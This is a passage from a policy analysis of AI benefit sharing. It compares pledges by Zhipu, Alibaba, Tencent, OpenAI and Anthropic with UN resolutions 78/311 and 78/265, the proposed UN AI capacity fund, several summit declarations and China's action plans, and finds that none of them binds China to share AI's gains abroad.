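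Zhipu is more specific in one passage of its interim results. Alongside its GLM-5.3 model, it launched an "Open Source Shield" with three "ongoing commitments". It will audit important open-source software for security flaws for free, give the volunteers who maintain such software free use of its models for defensive work, and build security checks into its coding tool. Zhipu says these volunteers need the most advanced capabilities but can least afford them.

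Zhipu's offer of free use to open-source maintainers is a form of benefit sharing. It can reach people abroad, since maintainers live all over the world and nothing in the text restricts the offer to China. By the end of June, Zhipu and its partners had found 2,436 flaws across 269 projects. The offer is much weaker as a commitment, because Zhipu doesn't specify how much free use it will provide or when the offer ends, and maintainers have to apply. Zhipu also warns readers not to treat the announcement's forward-looking statements as representations that it will achieve its plans. It is open about its commercial interest in the offer, saying that wide distribution brings feedback from real tasks and that published security work reassures business customers.

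### The common prosperity pledges of 2021

Chinese technology companies have promised to share very large sums before. In 2021 Tencent and Alibaba each pledged RMB 100 billion, about $15.5 billion at the time. In the preceding months, the government had demonstrated its power over both companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the initial public offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba RMB 18.2 billion for abusing its market power, and in July they blocked a merger of two game-streaming companies that Tencent backed.

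Tencent pledged its first RMB 50 billion in April for what it called sustainable social value, which included basic science, education and rural development. On August 17, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting on "common prosperity", the Communist Party's goal of narrowing the gap between rich and poor. The meeting called on high earners and companies to give more back to society. The next day, Tencent pledged a second RMB 50 billion for purposes such as raising low incomes and improving local healthcare. Alibaba promised on September 2 to spend its RMB 100 billion by 2025.

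Nearly all of the intended recipients were in China. Alibaba's ten measures included digital services for poorer regions, support for small businesses and farming, and better insurance for gig workers. Alibaba earmarked RMB 20 billion for a development fund in its home province, Zhejiang, which the government had chosen as a trial zone for common prosperity. The only measure involving other countries was to help small companies sell overseas, and its beneficiaries were the exporters.

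It is harder to say how much of this was a gift. Tencent has since listed its spending on the programmes separately when reporting adjusted profit, so investors can track it. Alibaba's total included spending on technology and on bringing more of the countryside online, which could also win it customers, so the total probably overstates what Alibaba gave up.

Still, the episode shows that large Chinese companies can commit money quickly when the state wants them to, without a new tax or a contract. The state wanted help for people in China, and the companies provided it, but they were also capable of giving abroad. In March 2020 the foundations of Alibaba and its co-founder Jack Ma sent masks and test kits to all 54 African countries. Beijing might therefore get results if it asked companies to share AI profits abroad. But Alibaba and Tencent were very profitable in 2021, whereas Zhipu is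 losing money. Political pressure also fades. Officials talked less about common prosperity once reviving growth became more urgent, and a recipient in another country would have had no way to make the companies keep their promises.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Chinese companies have no rule like OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns, which limited the first investors to 100 times their money. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

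The non-profit that controlled OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares in exchange, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It will be entitled to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and it also appoints the company's directors. The charity's claim therefore grows with OpenAI's profits without anyone having to make new decisions to donate, although issuing new shares dilutes it. The foundation said it would start with $25 billion for health research and protection against risks from AI.

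People outside the United States may gain a great deal from this, since a cure developed in one country can be used in others. But the foundation doesn't owe them any particular amount. OpenAI's 2018 charter declares a primary duty to humanity and promises to distribute benefits broadly, but it gives no figures and names no recipients. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold the foundation to its charitable purpose, but foreign governments, such as Ghana's, have no power to do so.

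Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of its directors. The trust could press for benefit sharing, but it receives no share of the profits that it could distribute itself. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all of its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is a personal one, and the founders choose who receives the money.

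| Question | Zhipu | Alibaba and Tencent, 2021 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The company, by its own announcement | Each company, by public pledge | The foundation, by its charitable purpose | Directors, by the public purpose |
| What triggers the duty? | An application for free use | None; Alibaba set a 2025 deadline | None for grants; the stake gains value with the company | Nothing specified |
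| What is shared? | Security audits and free model use, without a stated amount | RMB 100 billion each | A stake of about 26% in October 2025; $25 billion in planned grants | No set amount |
| Who receives it? | Open-source maintainers anywhere | Almost entirely people in China | Humanity, with no shares set by country | Humanity |
| What makes it hold? | Reputation | Political pressure | Two state attorneys general | Large shareholders and the trust |

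None of these companies owes a stated amount to people in other countries. The clearest difference between the Chinese and American laboratories is who, besides private investors, will profit if one of them becomes enormously rich. A charity with a worldwide purpose would profit from OpenAI's success, while Chinese public funds would profit, on a much smaller scale, from the success of Zhipu or DeepSeek. When Zhipu became a joint-stock company in 2025, three funds whose names link them to China's social security fund, the city of Beijing and one of its districts together held about 4.4% of it. Dividends on shares like these would go to public funds in China.

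## UN resolutions and summit declarations that China sponsored or signed

Unlike a company, a government can offer public money and a vote at the United Nations. China has sponsored or signed several international texts on AI since 2023, and it proposed one of them. That text concerns capacity-building, the UN's term for helping a country develop and use a technology on its own, through training, equipment, advice and institutions.

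### China's resolution of July 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 without a vote on July 1, 2024. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports that more than 140 of the 193 UN members co-sponsored it. The United States also supported the resolution.

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) gives its reasons in a preamble, then states what the Assembly wants in fifteen numbered operative paragraphs. The verb at the start of each paragraph indicates how strongly the Assembly is urging action. Six paragraphs begin with "calls upon" and five with the milder "encourages". The other four use "resolves", "supports", "looks forward" and "requests". The word "must" occurs only once in the operative paragraphs, in a reminder that states have to respect existing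 international law and human rights.

In paragraph 2, the Assembly encourages "the international community" and other interested parties to give developing countries more financing and technical help, "including by drawing on voluntary cooperative initiatives". It sets no amount or deadline, and because the request is addressed to the whole international community, no particular government can be held responsible for failing to pay.

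Paragraph 5, on technology, comes closest to a duty to share. In it, the Assembly encourages all member states, especially developed countries and developing countries "in a position to do so", to train people, exchange knowledge, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". China regards itself as a developing country, so it can judge for itself whether it is in a position to help.

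The phrase "mutually agreed terms" means that the owner of a technology has to consent to the transfer and can set a price. A text containing this phrase can still impose a duty to share. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty on genetic resources such as medicinal plants, users must share the benefits with the country that provided the resource, and the agreed terms settle only how they do so. Resolution 78/311 imposes no such duty, so the parties are also free to agree on nothing.

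Paragraph 8 is the only operative paragraph that mentions the private sector by name. In it, the Assembly encourages companies, along with governments, universities and others, to take steps, "as appropriate", so that everyone can enjoy the benefits of AI. Alibaba could cite either its free models or its paid ones as such a step. On open-source AI, in paragraph 7, the Assembly only encourages states to consider both its benefits and its risks as they expand its use.

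The most definite task in the resolution is in paragraph 15, which asks UN Secretary-General António Guterres to report on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity. The report was for the Assembly session that began in September 2025. He had to produce it "within existing resources", so even this task came with no new money.

The resolution is clearer than the company pledges about what countries might share and who should receive it. It identifies developing countries as the recipients throughout and lists many useful, practical things to share. But it doesn't require any state to do anything in particular, and no event, such as a Chinese company making very large profits, would create such a requirement.

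### The American resolution of March 2024

Three months earlier, the Assembly had adopted a US-led resolution, 78/265, also without a vote. China was not among the 55 sponsors listed on the draft circulated on March 11. By the time the Assembly adopted the resolution on March 21, more than 120 other countries had backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, and China had joined them.

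The table compares the Chinese resolution with the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Paragraph numbers are in brackets.

| Subject | US-led resolution, March 2024 | China-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between countries | Resolves to bridge them (1) | Resolves to bridge them and to cooperate more on capacity-building (1) |
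| Technology transfer | Calls on states to mobilise it "urgently", on mutually agreed terms (4f) | Encourages it, on mutually agreed terms (5) |
| Finance | Calls on states to mobilise it for developing countries (4f) | Encourages more of it, including through voluntary initiatives (2) |
| Who should help most | All member states, without distinction (4) | Developed countries, and developing ones that are able to (5) |
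| Companies | Should obey the law and respect human rights (9) | Should help everyone enjoy AI's benefits, "as appropriate" (8) |
| Open-source AI | Encourages research on its role in closing the gaps (6o) | Encourages states to weigh its benefits and risks (7) |
| Follow-up | No report requested | Report by the Secretary-General (15) |

The American resolution covers risk in much more detail than China's. Its paragraph 6 has seventeen sub-points, most of them on matters such as testing, privacy, labelling and human oversight. Paragraph 5 calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China's resolution has one short passage on rights and almost nothing on testing.

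The two resolutions hardly differ on sharing. If anything, the American wording is a little firmer, because it uses "urgently" and "calls upon", which is stronger than "encourages" in UN drafting. Only the American resolution contains the phrase "sharing the benefits", but this deserves little weight because the phrase describes work that UN agencies must do within their existing budgets.

China's text goes further than the American resolution in singling out developed countries as the ones that should help most. It also has a paragraph, adopted by the Assembly in July, that calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The American resolution had already used these words, but within a long sentence about the need for collaboration. Chinese diplomats can quote the new paragraph to oppose American limits on selling advanced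 chips to China. Other countries could also cite it if Beijing restricted exports of Chinese models.

Resolution 78/311 is poor evidence of a specifically Chinese commitment to share AI's gains, because the United States had agreed to nearly the same language in March, when American companies held a clear lead.

### What consensus and co-sponsorship prove

Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations that governments are legally free to ignore. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai who strongly favour a central role for the UN, concede that nearly all of its AI instruments are non-binding guidelines and that it is therefore unclear how far states carry them out.

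Adoption by consensus means that no delegation asked for a vote, so some governments may have disliked the text or not cared about it. A government may let a resolution pass because opposing it in public would be harder than accepting language that imposes no duty. Jiang and Jiang note that agreement among so many members also means avoiding sensitive subjects, and the UN's main AI texts of 2024 largely left out military uses for this reason.

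Co-sponsoring a resolution shows somewhat more support than letting it pass in silence, because the government has put its name to the text. China, as the author, is the most open to diplomatic pressure over it. A minister from Zambia or Laos who wants Chinese help with computing power can quote paragraph 5 in a meeting, and a Chinese official would find it awkward to answer that the paragraph means nothing. But a co-sponsor has no more legal duty than a state that did not sponsor the resolution.

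UN General Assembly resolutions can sometimes help to show that a binding rule of customary law exists or is emerging, according to the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Customary law arises when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. A resolution that refers to voluntary initiatives and mutually agreed terms is evidence against such a rule, because it suggests that its supporters believed they were free to choose.

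Precise wording doesn't guarantee results either. A 1970 UN General Assembly resolution set the 0.7% aid target and specified the amount, the donors and a mid-1970s deadline, but most rich countries still miss the target.

Another Assembly resolution of 1970, which declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, had more success. The negotiations that followed led to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. Article 82 of that treaty covers oil and minerals from the outer continental shelf, more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. A state that exploits them pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1% of the value or volume in the sixth year, rising by one percentage point a year to 7%. The money goes through an international authority to the treaty's members, with particular regard to developing countries. The article is legally binding and sets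 out when a state must pay, how much and to whom, although no state had begun to pay by 2025.

China is a party to that convention and to the Nagoya Protocol, and the United States is a party to neither. China therefore has no general objection to binding rules on sharing benefits. But it had its own reasons to accept them in these fields, since it has many genetic resources that foreigners could use, and in 1982 it had far less offshore technology than the rich countries. In AI, it would be one of the two countries with the most to share.

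### The proposed UN fund

Neither of the 2024 resolutions settled who would pay for capacity-building. In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries, proposed a global fund for AI. The fund would give every country a minimum level of computing power, data, skills and usable models.

Governments weakened the idea the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted by consensus as part of the Pact for the Future. Instead of creating the fund, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the experts' proposal into account, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. China agreed to this request by joining the consensus.

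In July 2025, Guterres delivered the study, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where there is little reliable electricity or computing power and hardly any trained staff, to tier 4, where companies build the most advanced models. Private investors rarely lend to countries in the two lowest tiers, so the fund would start with them. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion could bring a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years.

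Most of the money would come from voluntary contributions by governments and charitable foundations. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the spending, with independent panels to assess the projects. Guterres also suggested several less usual sources:

- Large technology platforms could form a group and donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, the platforms would need to handle $6 trillion in transactions to raise $3 billion.
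- Donor governments could make long-term pledges that a treasury manager turns into bonds, so that the money is available at once. The model is a scheme for vaccines, in which donors sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years.
- Creditor governments could cancel part of a poor country's debt if it invested the same amount in AI capacity.

The platform donation is the closest proposal in the UN debate to a windfall clause, because the amount would grow with the companies' sales. But it would not depend on profits, the rate is tiny, and a company could leave the group at any time. Only the bond scheme would bind donors, and those donors would be governments, which would pay sums they had fixed in advance.

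Two of these ideas would suit China particularly well. Alibaba and Tencent run some of the world's largest payment and shopping platforms, so they would be obvious members of a donor group. China is also one of the biggest lenders to poor countries, so it could fund AI capacity by writing off loans. Neither Beijing nor the companies are known to have taken up either suggestion.

The fund has made slow progress. After submitting the study, Guterres announced that he would soon begin consultations on setting up the fund, to be called the Global Fund for AI Capacity Development, according to the United Nations. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion and called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, UN India reported. That comparison requires revenue of over $300 billion, which a few American companies have but no Chinese AI developer does.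 The target is also about a fifth of what Alibaba alone pledged to "common prosperity" at home in 2021. In Shanghai in July 2026, 22 months after the experts made their proposal, Guterres was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

### What China said about the money

China often speaks at the UN alongside the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries. In a joint statement in January 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) and China welcomed Guterres's study and asked for financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". That wording groups China with the countries that expect to receive help, even though Chinese companies build models close to the best in the world.

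In other settings, Chinese diplomats describe their country as a giver. China and Zambia lead a UN Group of Friends for cooperation on AI capacity-building. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) told the group in May that China was a provider of public goods and warned against AI becoming a game for rich countries and the wealthy. He listed workshops that China had hosted and several Chinese initiatives, but did not mention the fund.

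The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, began in Geneva on July 6, 2026. Guterres called for wider access for the billions of people whom the technology has not reached (Global Issues, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about bridging AI divides. He asked countries to make universal benefit their starting point, keep the UN as the main channel and concentrate on capacity-building, and he said that China "helps countries share the benefits of AI". He also defended each country's right to choose its AI products without being forced to take sides. Xinhua's account of the speech, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), mentions no offer of money.

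China did contribute in kind to a network of AI centres that the UN launched on the eve of the dialogue. The network, an idea from Guterres's study, was set up to exchange knowledge and train people in AI. A centre at Fudan University is a founding member, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). Shen Jian, China's deputy ambassador, said that developing countries needed more concrete and lasting cooperation on training and applications, and offered to help the network find more partners. More than 20 countries had nominated centres by mid-July, so China's contribution is welcome but not unusual.

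The same pattern continued after Geneva. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, told a UN event in the Chinese city of Xi'an that all countries should have "equal benefits" from AI. Sun cited resolution 78/311 as an example of China honouring its commitments (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026). Getting a resolution adopted is an achievement, but it is odd evidence of a kept promise because the resolution calls for future action. Sun praised Guterres's work on the Global Digital Compact but did not mention the fund that came out of it.

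On September 23, Fu addressed a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. He objected to exclusive technology clubs and encouraged countries to keep AI open and open-source, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, but again there was no offer of money.

No Chinese or American contribution to the fund is publicly known, but the fund does not exist yet, and governments seldom pledge money before they know the rules. China may also prefer channels that it runs itself. In a pooled fund, a committee would decide which countries got Chinese money and might spend it on American cloud services. China chooses the guests, teachers and equipment for its own workshops. Jiang and Jiang write that the UN depends on cooperation from its richest and most technically advanced members. However, they recommend that China contribute ideas, practical examples and open-source innovation,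 and do not mention paying into a fund.

### Four summits

Governments have also issued declarations at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. These are political statements that signatories cannot enforce in court. The table shows who joined the main government text at each summit. For Seoul it shows the ministers' statement, because China did not take part in the smaller leaders' session.

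| Summit and text | China | United States | Britain | On access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Recognises that countries should share the benefits equitably |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Yes | No | No | Makes wider access a priority, to reduce digital divides |
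| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supports affordable access to basic AI resources, through a voluntary charter |

The Bletchley Declaration was mainly about the dangers of the most advanced models. Its line on developing countries welcomes other people's policies without committing the signatories to any action.

In Seoul in May 2024, Chinese officials attended the ministers' session, but China didn't sign its statement. The statement was more explicit about sharing than the Bletchley one, and the United States and Britain both accepted it. Judging by signatures alone, the United States would seem keener on sharing than China at the time.

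The Paris summit nine months later suggested the opposite. About 60 signatories, including China, endorsed a statement that put access to AI first among its priorities. The United States and Britain did not sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against heavy regulation in his speech there, and the British government said the text was too vague on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Neither government objected mainly to the cost of sharing AI, and the statement did not require anyone to contribute. Funding came through a separate partnership launched at the summit, Current AI, which began with $400 million for AI in the public interest. France, India, Kenya and several other governments backed it at the launch, but China did not.

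China, the United States and Britain were among the more than 80 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which includes the idea that AI fulfils its promise only if humanity shares the benefits. The main instrument for this is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic resources such as computing power but is explicitly voluntary and non-binding. The Trump administration had refused to endorse the Paris text a year earlier, and it probably accepted this one more because the declaration demanded little than because its views had changed.

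China has signed slightly more summit declarations than the United States since 2025, but it has not taken on more duties by doing so. None of the four texts would require China to spend money abroad.

### The BRICS statement

American reluctance can't explain every weak text. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, issued a statement on global AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The United States had no say in it. Jiang and Jiang quote the leaders' opening demand that countries pursue AI governance through the UN system, as a fully inclusive and representative framework.

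The BRICS leaders wanted AI governance to meet the needs of the Global South, the usual term for developing countries in Chinese and UN documents. They supported fairer access to the technology and more cooperation on open-source AI. They also raised fair payment for people whose work and data go into AI models. Such payments could move substantial sums across borders if, for example, a Chinese developer had to compensate Brazilian newspapers, but the leaders did not agree on a rate or a system for collecting the money.

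If China had wanted to promise more and the United States had been the only obstacle, this summit was a good place to do it. Another member may have resisted, since the group works by consensus and India and Russia have AI ambitions of their own. China could still have announced its own contribution alongside the statement, as governments often do at summits.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

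In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Companies from these two countries are the most likely to earn a windfall from AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the deal narrow. At the UN, 128 of 194 speakers in that autumn's general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

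Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China stressed in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

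Benefit sharing does not appear in any of these accounts. This is understandable, because the two governments met to reduce dangers to each other, and the countries that would gain from sharing did not take part. Each government has reason to fear that taxing or binding its own companies to benefit foreigners would help the other's companies. A joint commitment would weaken that fear because both would accept the same terms. The prospects for one are poor for now. At the Security Council meeting in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios said that talks between countries on AI must not "drift toward global governance", and a shared levy on AI profits would be a clear case of what he opposes.

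## China's national plans for AI cooperation abroad

Between October 2023 and July 2026, China put forward five documents on AI cooperation abroad. Any promise that goes beyond the UN texts should appear in them, because China is free to promise more there than at the UN, where it needs wording that nearly 200 governments can accept.

### The first two documents

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme for building and financing ports, railways and other projects abroad. The Chinese foreign ministry's text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is mostly about how countries should govern AI, with passages on testing, privacy, ethics and military use. Two passages cover sharing. In one, China calls for "global collaboration" to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies publicly available "under open-source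 terms". The other, on help for developing countries, begins "Efforts should be made", without saying who should make them.

The initiative also asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. This protects countries from interference but doesn't entitle them to assistance. Laos, for example, could cite it against a country that blocks its chip purchases, but not to claim access to a Chinese company's models. China was still using the text in November 2025, when it submitted it again to a UN commission on science and technology, according to UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025).

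The second document, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, was more practical. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented it at a UN meeting in September 2024, two months after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) told the delegates that China "will take 10 major actions", but the plan itself is less definite. lcbackerblog's *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025) reprints it in full, and nine of the ten actions open with a statement that China or its government "is ready to" do something, such as build joint laboratories, develop AI models for farming and health care, or create language data. Being ready to cooperate commits China, at most, to giving a serious answer when another country asks.

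Only two of the ten actions contain the word "will". The Chinese government says it will run short- and medium-term training programmes for developing countries, and that it will hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for these countries, by the end of 2025. The workshop promise, one of the cheapest China could have made, is the only Chinese action in the five documents with both a number and a date.

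In one action, the government also says that "Chinese AI industries and industrial alliances" are ready to exchange best practices with other countries and build open-source communities "in a responsible manner". No company signed this statement.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

The third document is the longest. It came out on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and covers thirteen areas:

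1. seizing the opportunities of AI together
2. innovation
3. the use of AI across industries
4. digital infrastructure
5. an open ecosystem, including open-source AI
6. high-quality data
7. energy and the environment
8. standards and norms
9. the use of AI by public bodies
10. safety
11. the UN's Global Digital Compact
12. capacity-building
13. governance that includes companies and researchers

A duty to share would most likely appear in areas 4, 5 and 12 of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The table shows who acts in each area, according to the plan and its Chinese original.

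| Area | Who acts | Main verbs | What is on offer | Recipient | Amount or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Infrastructure | "We" in English, nobody in Chinese | Speed up, support, assist | Clean power, networks, computing power, data centres | All countries, especially the Global South | None |
| 5. Open source | "We" in English, nobody in Chinese | Build, promote, facilitate | Open-source communities, "basic resources", documentation | None named | None |
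| 12. Capacity-building | "Leading countries in AI" | Encourage | Joint infrastructure and laboratories, training, datasets | Developing countries | None |

In the English text of the 2025 plan, area 4 states that "We need to" support countries in developing AI and assist the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing" it. The Chinese sentence has no subject. Chinese officials write most policy this way, including orders that their subordinates must obey, so the missing subject proves little by itself. But an order has a line at the top naming the provinces and ministries that must carry it out, and this plan has no such line. It opens with an appeal to "all parties", and the word "China" does not appear in its preamble or its thirteen areas.

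Much of area 4 of the 2025 plan comes from the 2024 plan, which had almost the same sentence about the Global South among its goals, followed by a list headed "China's Actions". The 2025 plan keeps the goal but drops the list, so it is weaker on who is obliged to act, although it sounds more ambitious.

Area 5 concerns open-source AI, where Chinese companies already share the most. The plan favours open sharing of "basic resources", which it does not define, and of technical and API documentation, which explains how to use a model or connect to it but does not include the model itself. The final sentence supports an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" but does not specify who decides what is sensitive. Beijing could classify the best Chinese models as sensitive and stop their release without contradicting this passage.

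In area 12, the plan does identify who should act. It encourages leading AI countries to take "concrete actions", and China is plainly one of those countries, along with the United States. The suggested actions include joint laboratories and training, which could greatly help a country with few engineers. They also include "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", which are useful but commercial, since they bring sellers and buyers together.

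Foreign summaries have sometimes made the plan sound firmer than it is. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American National Standards Institute, lists "technology transfers" among the forms of support for developing countries. That term does not appear in the plan in either language, although area 2 calls for lower technology barriers. China's UN resolution of the previous year encouraged technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, so the plan offers less on this point.

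### From five campaigns to eight initiatives

China proposed the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative in New York in September 2025. "AI+" is the Chinese government's name for using AI in ordinary sectors of the economy. The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) proposes campaigns in five fields: public well-being, technology, industry, culture and training. It adds concrete uses to what the earlier texts proposed, such as telemedicine for remote regions and digital preservation of cultural treasures.

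One of its stated aims is to "bring the benefits of AI to people of all countries". But China "calls upon all countries" to run the campaigns themselves, according to their own conditions and on the basis of mutual benefit. A health ministry in Malawi that accepted the invitation would spend its own budget. The closest the document comes to sharing is a line on developing and sharing educational materials together.

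The fifth document came from a different part of the government, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is China's planning agency. The NDRC and other departments issued the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development on July 17, 2026. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) does not name the other departments. The Chinese text, which Yicai printed, is about a page long and lists eight "initiatives" (行动, literally "actions").

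| Initiative | Main verbs | What it covers | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Advance, build together | Data flows across borders, shared collections of text in many languages | None named |
| Computing power | Provide, build jointly | Computing services, infrastructure that runs on green energy | Developing countries |
| Open source | Encourage, promote, support | Sharing of models, algorithms and tools | All countries, for local innovation |
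| Applications | Deepen, support | Industrial cooperation, digital capacity-building | Developing countries |
| Talent | Build together, promote | Joint training, skills certificates | None named |
| Rules and standards | Build together, coordinate | Compatible technical standards | None named |
| Safety | Build together, strengthen | Information on cyber threats, best practices | None named |
| AI for good | Uphold, contribute | Ethics, "public scientific goods" | The Global South |

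None of the eight specifies an amount, a deadline or who is responsible. Xi announced separate offers with figures on the same day, so China's offers that week were, taken together, more specific than this plan.

The strongest line is the one on computing power, 面向发展中国家提供普惠智算服务, "provide inclusive intelligent-computing services to developing countries". An outsider can check whether anyone has provided a service, while a pledge to "promote" or "encourage" is hard to check. The only clue to the price is the word 普惠, "inclusive". Chinese readers know it best from 普惠金融, inclusive finance, which means bringing loans and other banking services to small businesses and farmers, who still pay interest. "Inclusive" computing could therefore mean free machine time for Ethiopian universities or Alibaba's ordinary cloud service at a modest discount.

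The 2026 plan goes further on open source than the 2025 plan. The 2025 text specified documentation, while the 2026 text refers to "general-purpose large models, basic algorithms and tool components" (通用大模型、基础算法、工具组件) and supports countries that want to build their own systems on open models. The verb is still "promote", so Moonshot could keep its next model private without breaching the plan, and a company that published only models two years out of date would arguably be following it. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) says the plan "encourages countries" to build open-source communities together, but the Chinese text encourages this without naming who should do it. An English summary of the 2025 plan also added a party missing from the Chinese.

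The plan's phrase about public scientific goods is 为全球南方贡献公共科学产品 ("contribute public scientific goods to the Global South"). It comes closer to benefit sharing than anything else in the plan, because "contribute" suggests a gift and the recipient is clear. It is also the least explained. A public scientific good might be a weather model, a database of crop diseases or a set of published papers. The phrase appears in the last sentence of the last initiative, which is mostly about ethics, so it probably doesn't refer to a large programme. Even if carried out generously, it would share research results but not company profits.

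Without targets, it is hard to judge whether the plan has succeeded. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) reports that, for the third year in a row, the NDRC released a collection of ten success stories, *AI from China Benefits the World*, alongside the plan. Such stories can show that some projects work, but the NDRC chooses which ones to include.

### What "shared benefits" means

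Chinese diplomats describe their approach to cooperation as 共商共建共享, which the government translates as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The phrase comes from the Belt and Road, where it was a guiding principle in the government's 2015 blueprint, and the Communist Party wrote it into its constitution in 2017. In the 2023 AI initiative, China applies the principle to making rules together, in a sentence that welcomes governments, companies and individuals to promote the governance of AI.

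In a Belt and Road project, the partners first plan something together, then each contributes to it, and then each benefits from it. China's Exim Bank lent most of the money for the railway from Mombasa to Nairobi, which opened in 2017, and a Chinese company built it. Kenya got the railway and took on the debt, the builder earned its fee, and the bank earns interest. The terms are debatable, but a deal like this fits the three-part formula because both sides gain from something they built together, and neither gives up part of a gain it made elsewhere.

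The Chinese verb for "share", 共享, combines 共, "together", with 享, "enjoy". In English, sharing a cake can mean handing over half of it, whereas 共享 describes several people enjoying the same thing and doesn't need a giver. The word occurs seven times in the Chinese text of the 2025 plan. One use describes a general spirit of openness. The other six refer to sharing infrastructure, basic resources, documentation, data, information about threats, and best practices, but not profits or other gains from AI.

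Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 plan uses 惠益分享, the Chinese term for benefit sharing as a legal duty and the standard translation in discussions of the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources. Under the protocol, a country can have a claim even if it took no part in the research, whereas the Belt and Road formula ties a country's share to taking part. Under that formula, if Moonshot made a fortune selling subscriptions in Japan, Bolivia could not expect a share because it was not a partner in that business.

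The Chinese government has written about sharing AI's gains with its own people. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on the domestic AI+ programme, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. One aim in the Chinese text is to let "all the people" share the fruits of AI development (使全体人民共享人工智能发展成果). The same sentence mentions serving Chinese modernisation, so "all the people" refers to the people of China. The aim gives no citizen a right to payment, but it names AI's gains as the thing to share, which the plans for cooperation abroad do not do.

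### AI as an "international public good"

Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the provider can't stop anyone from using. A weather forecast on the radio is a simple example. An AI model that anyone can download comes fairly close, although running it takes expensive computers. A paid subscription to the same model does not qualify, because the company can cut off anyone who stops paying.

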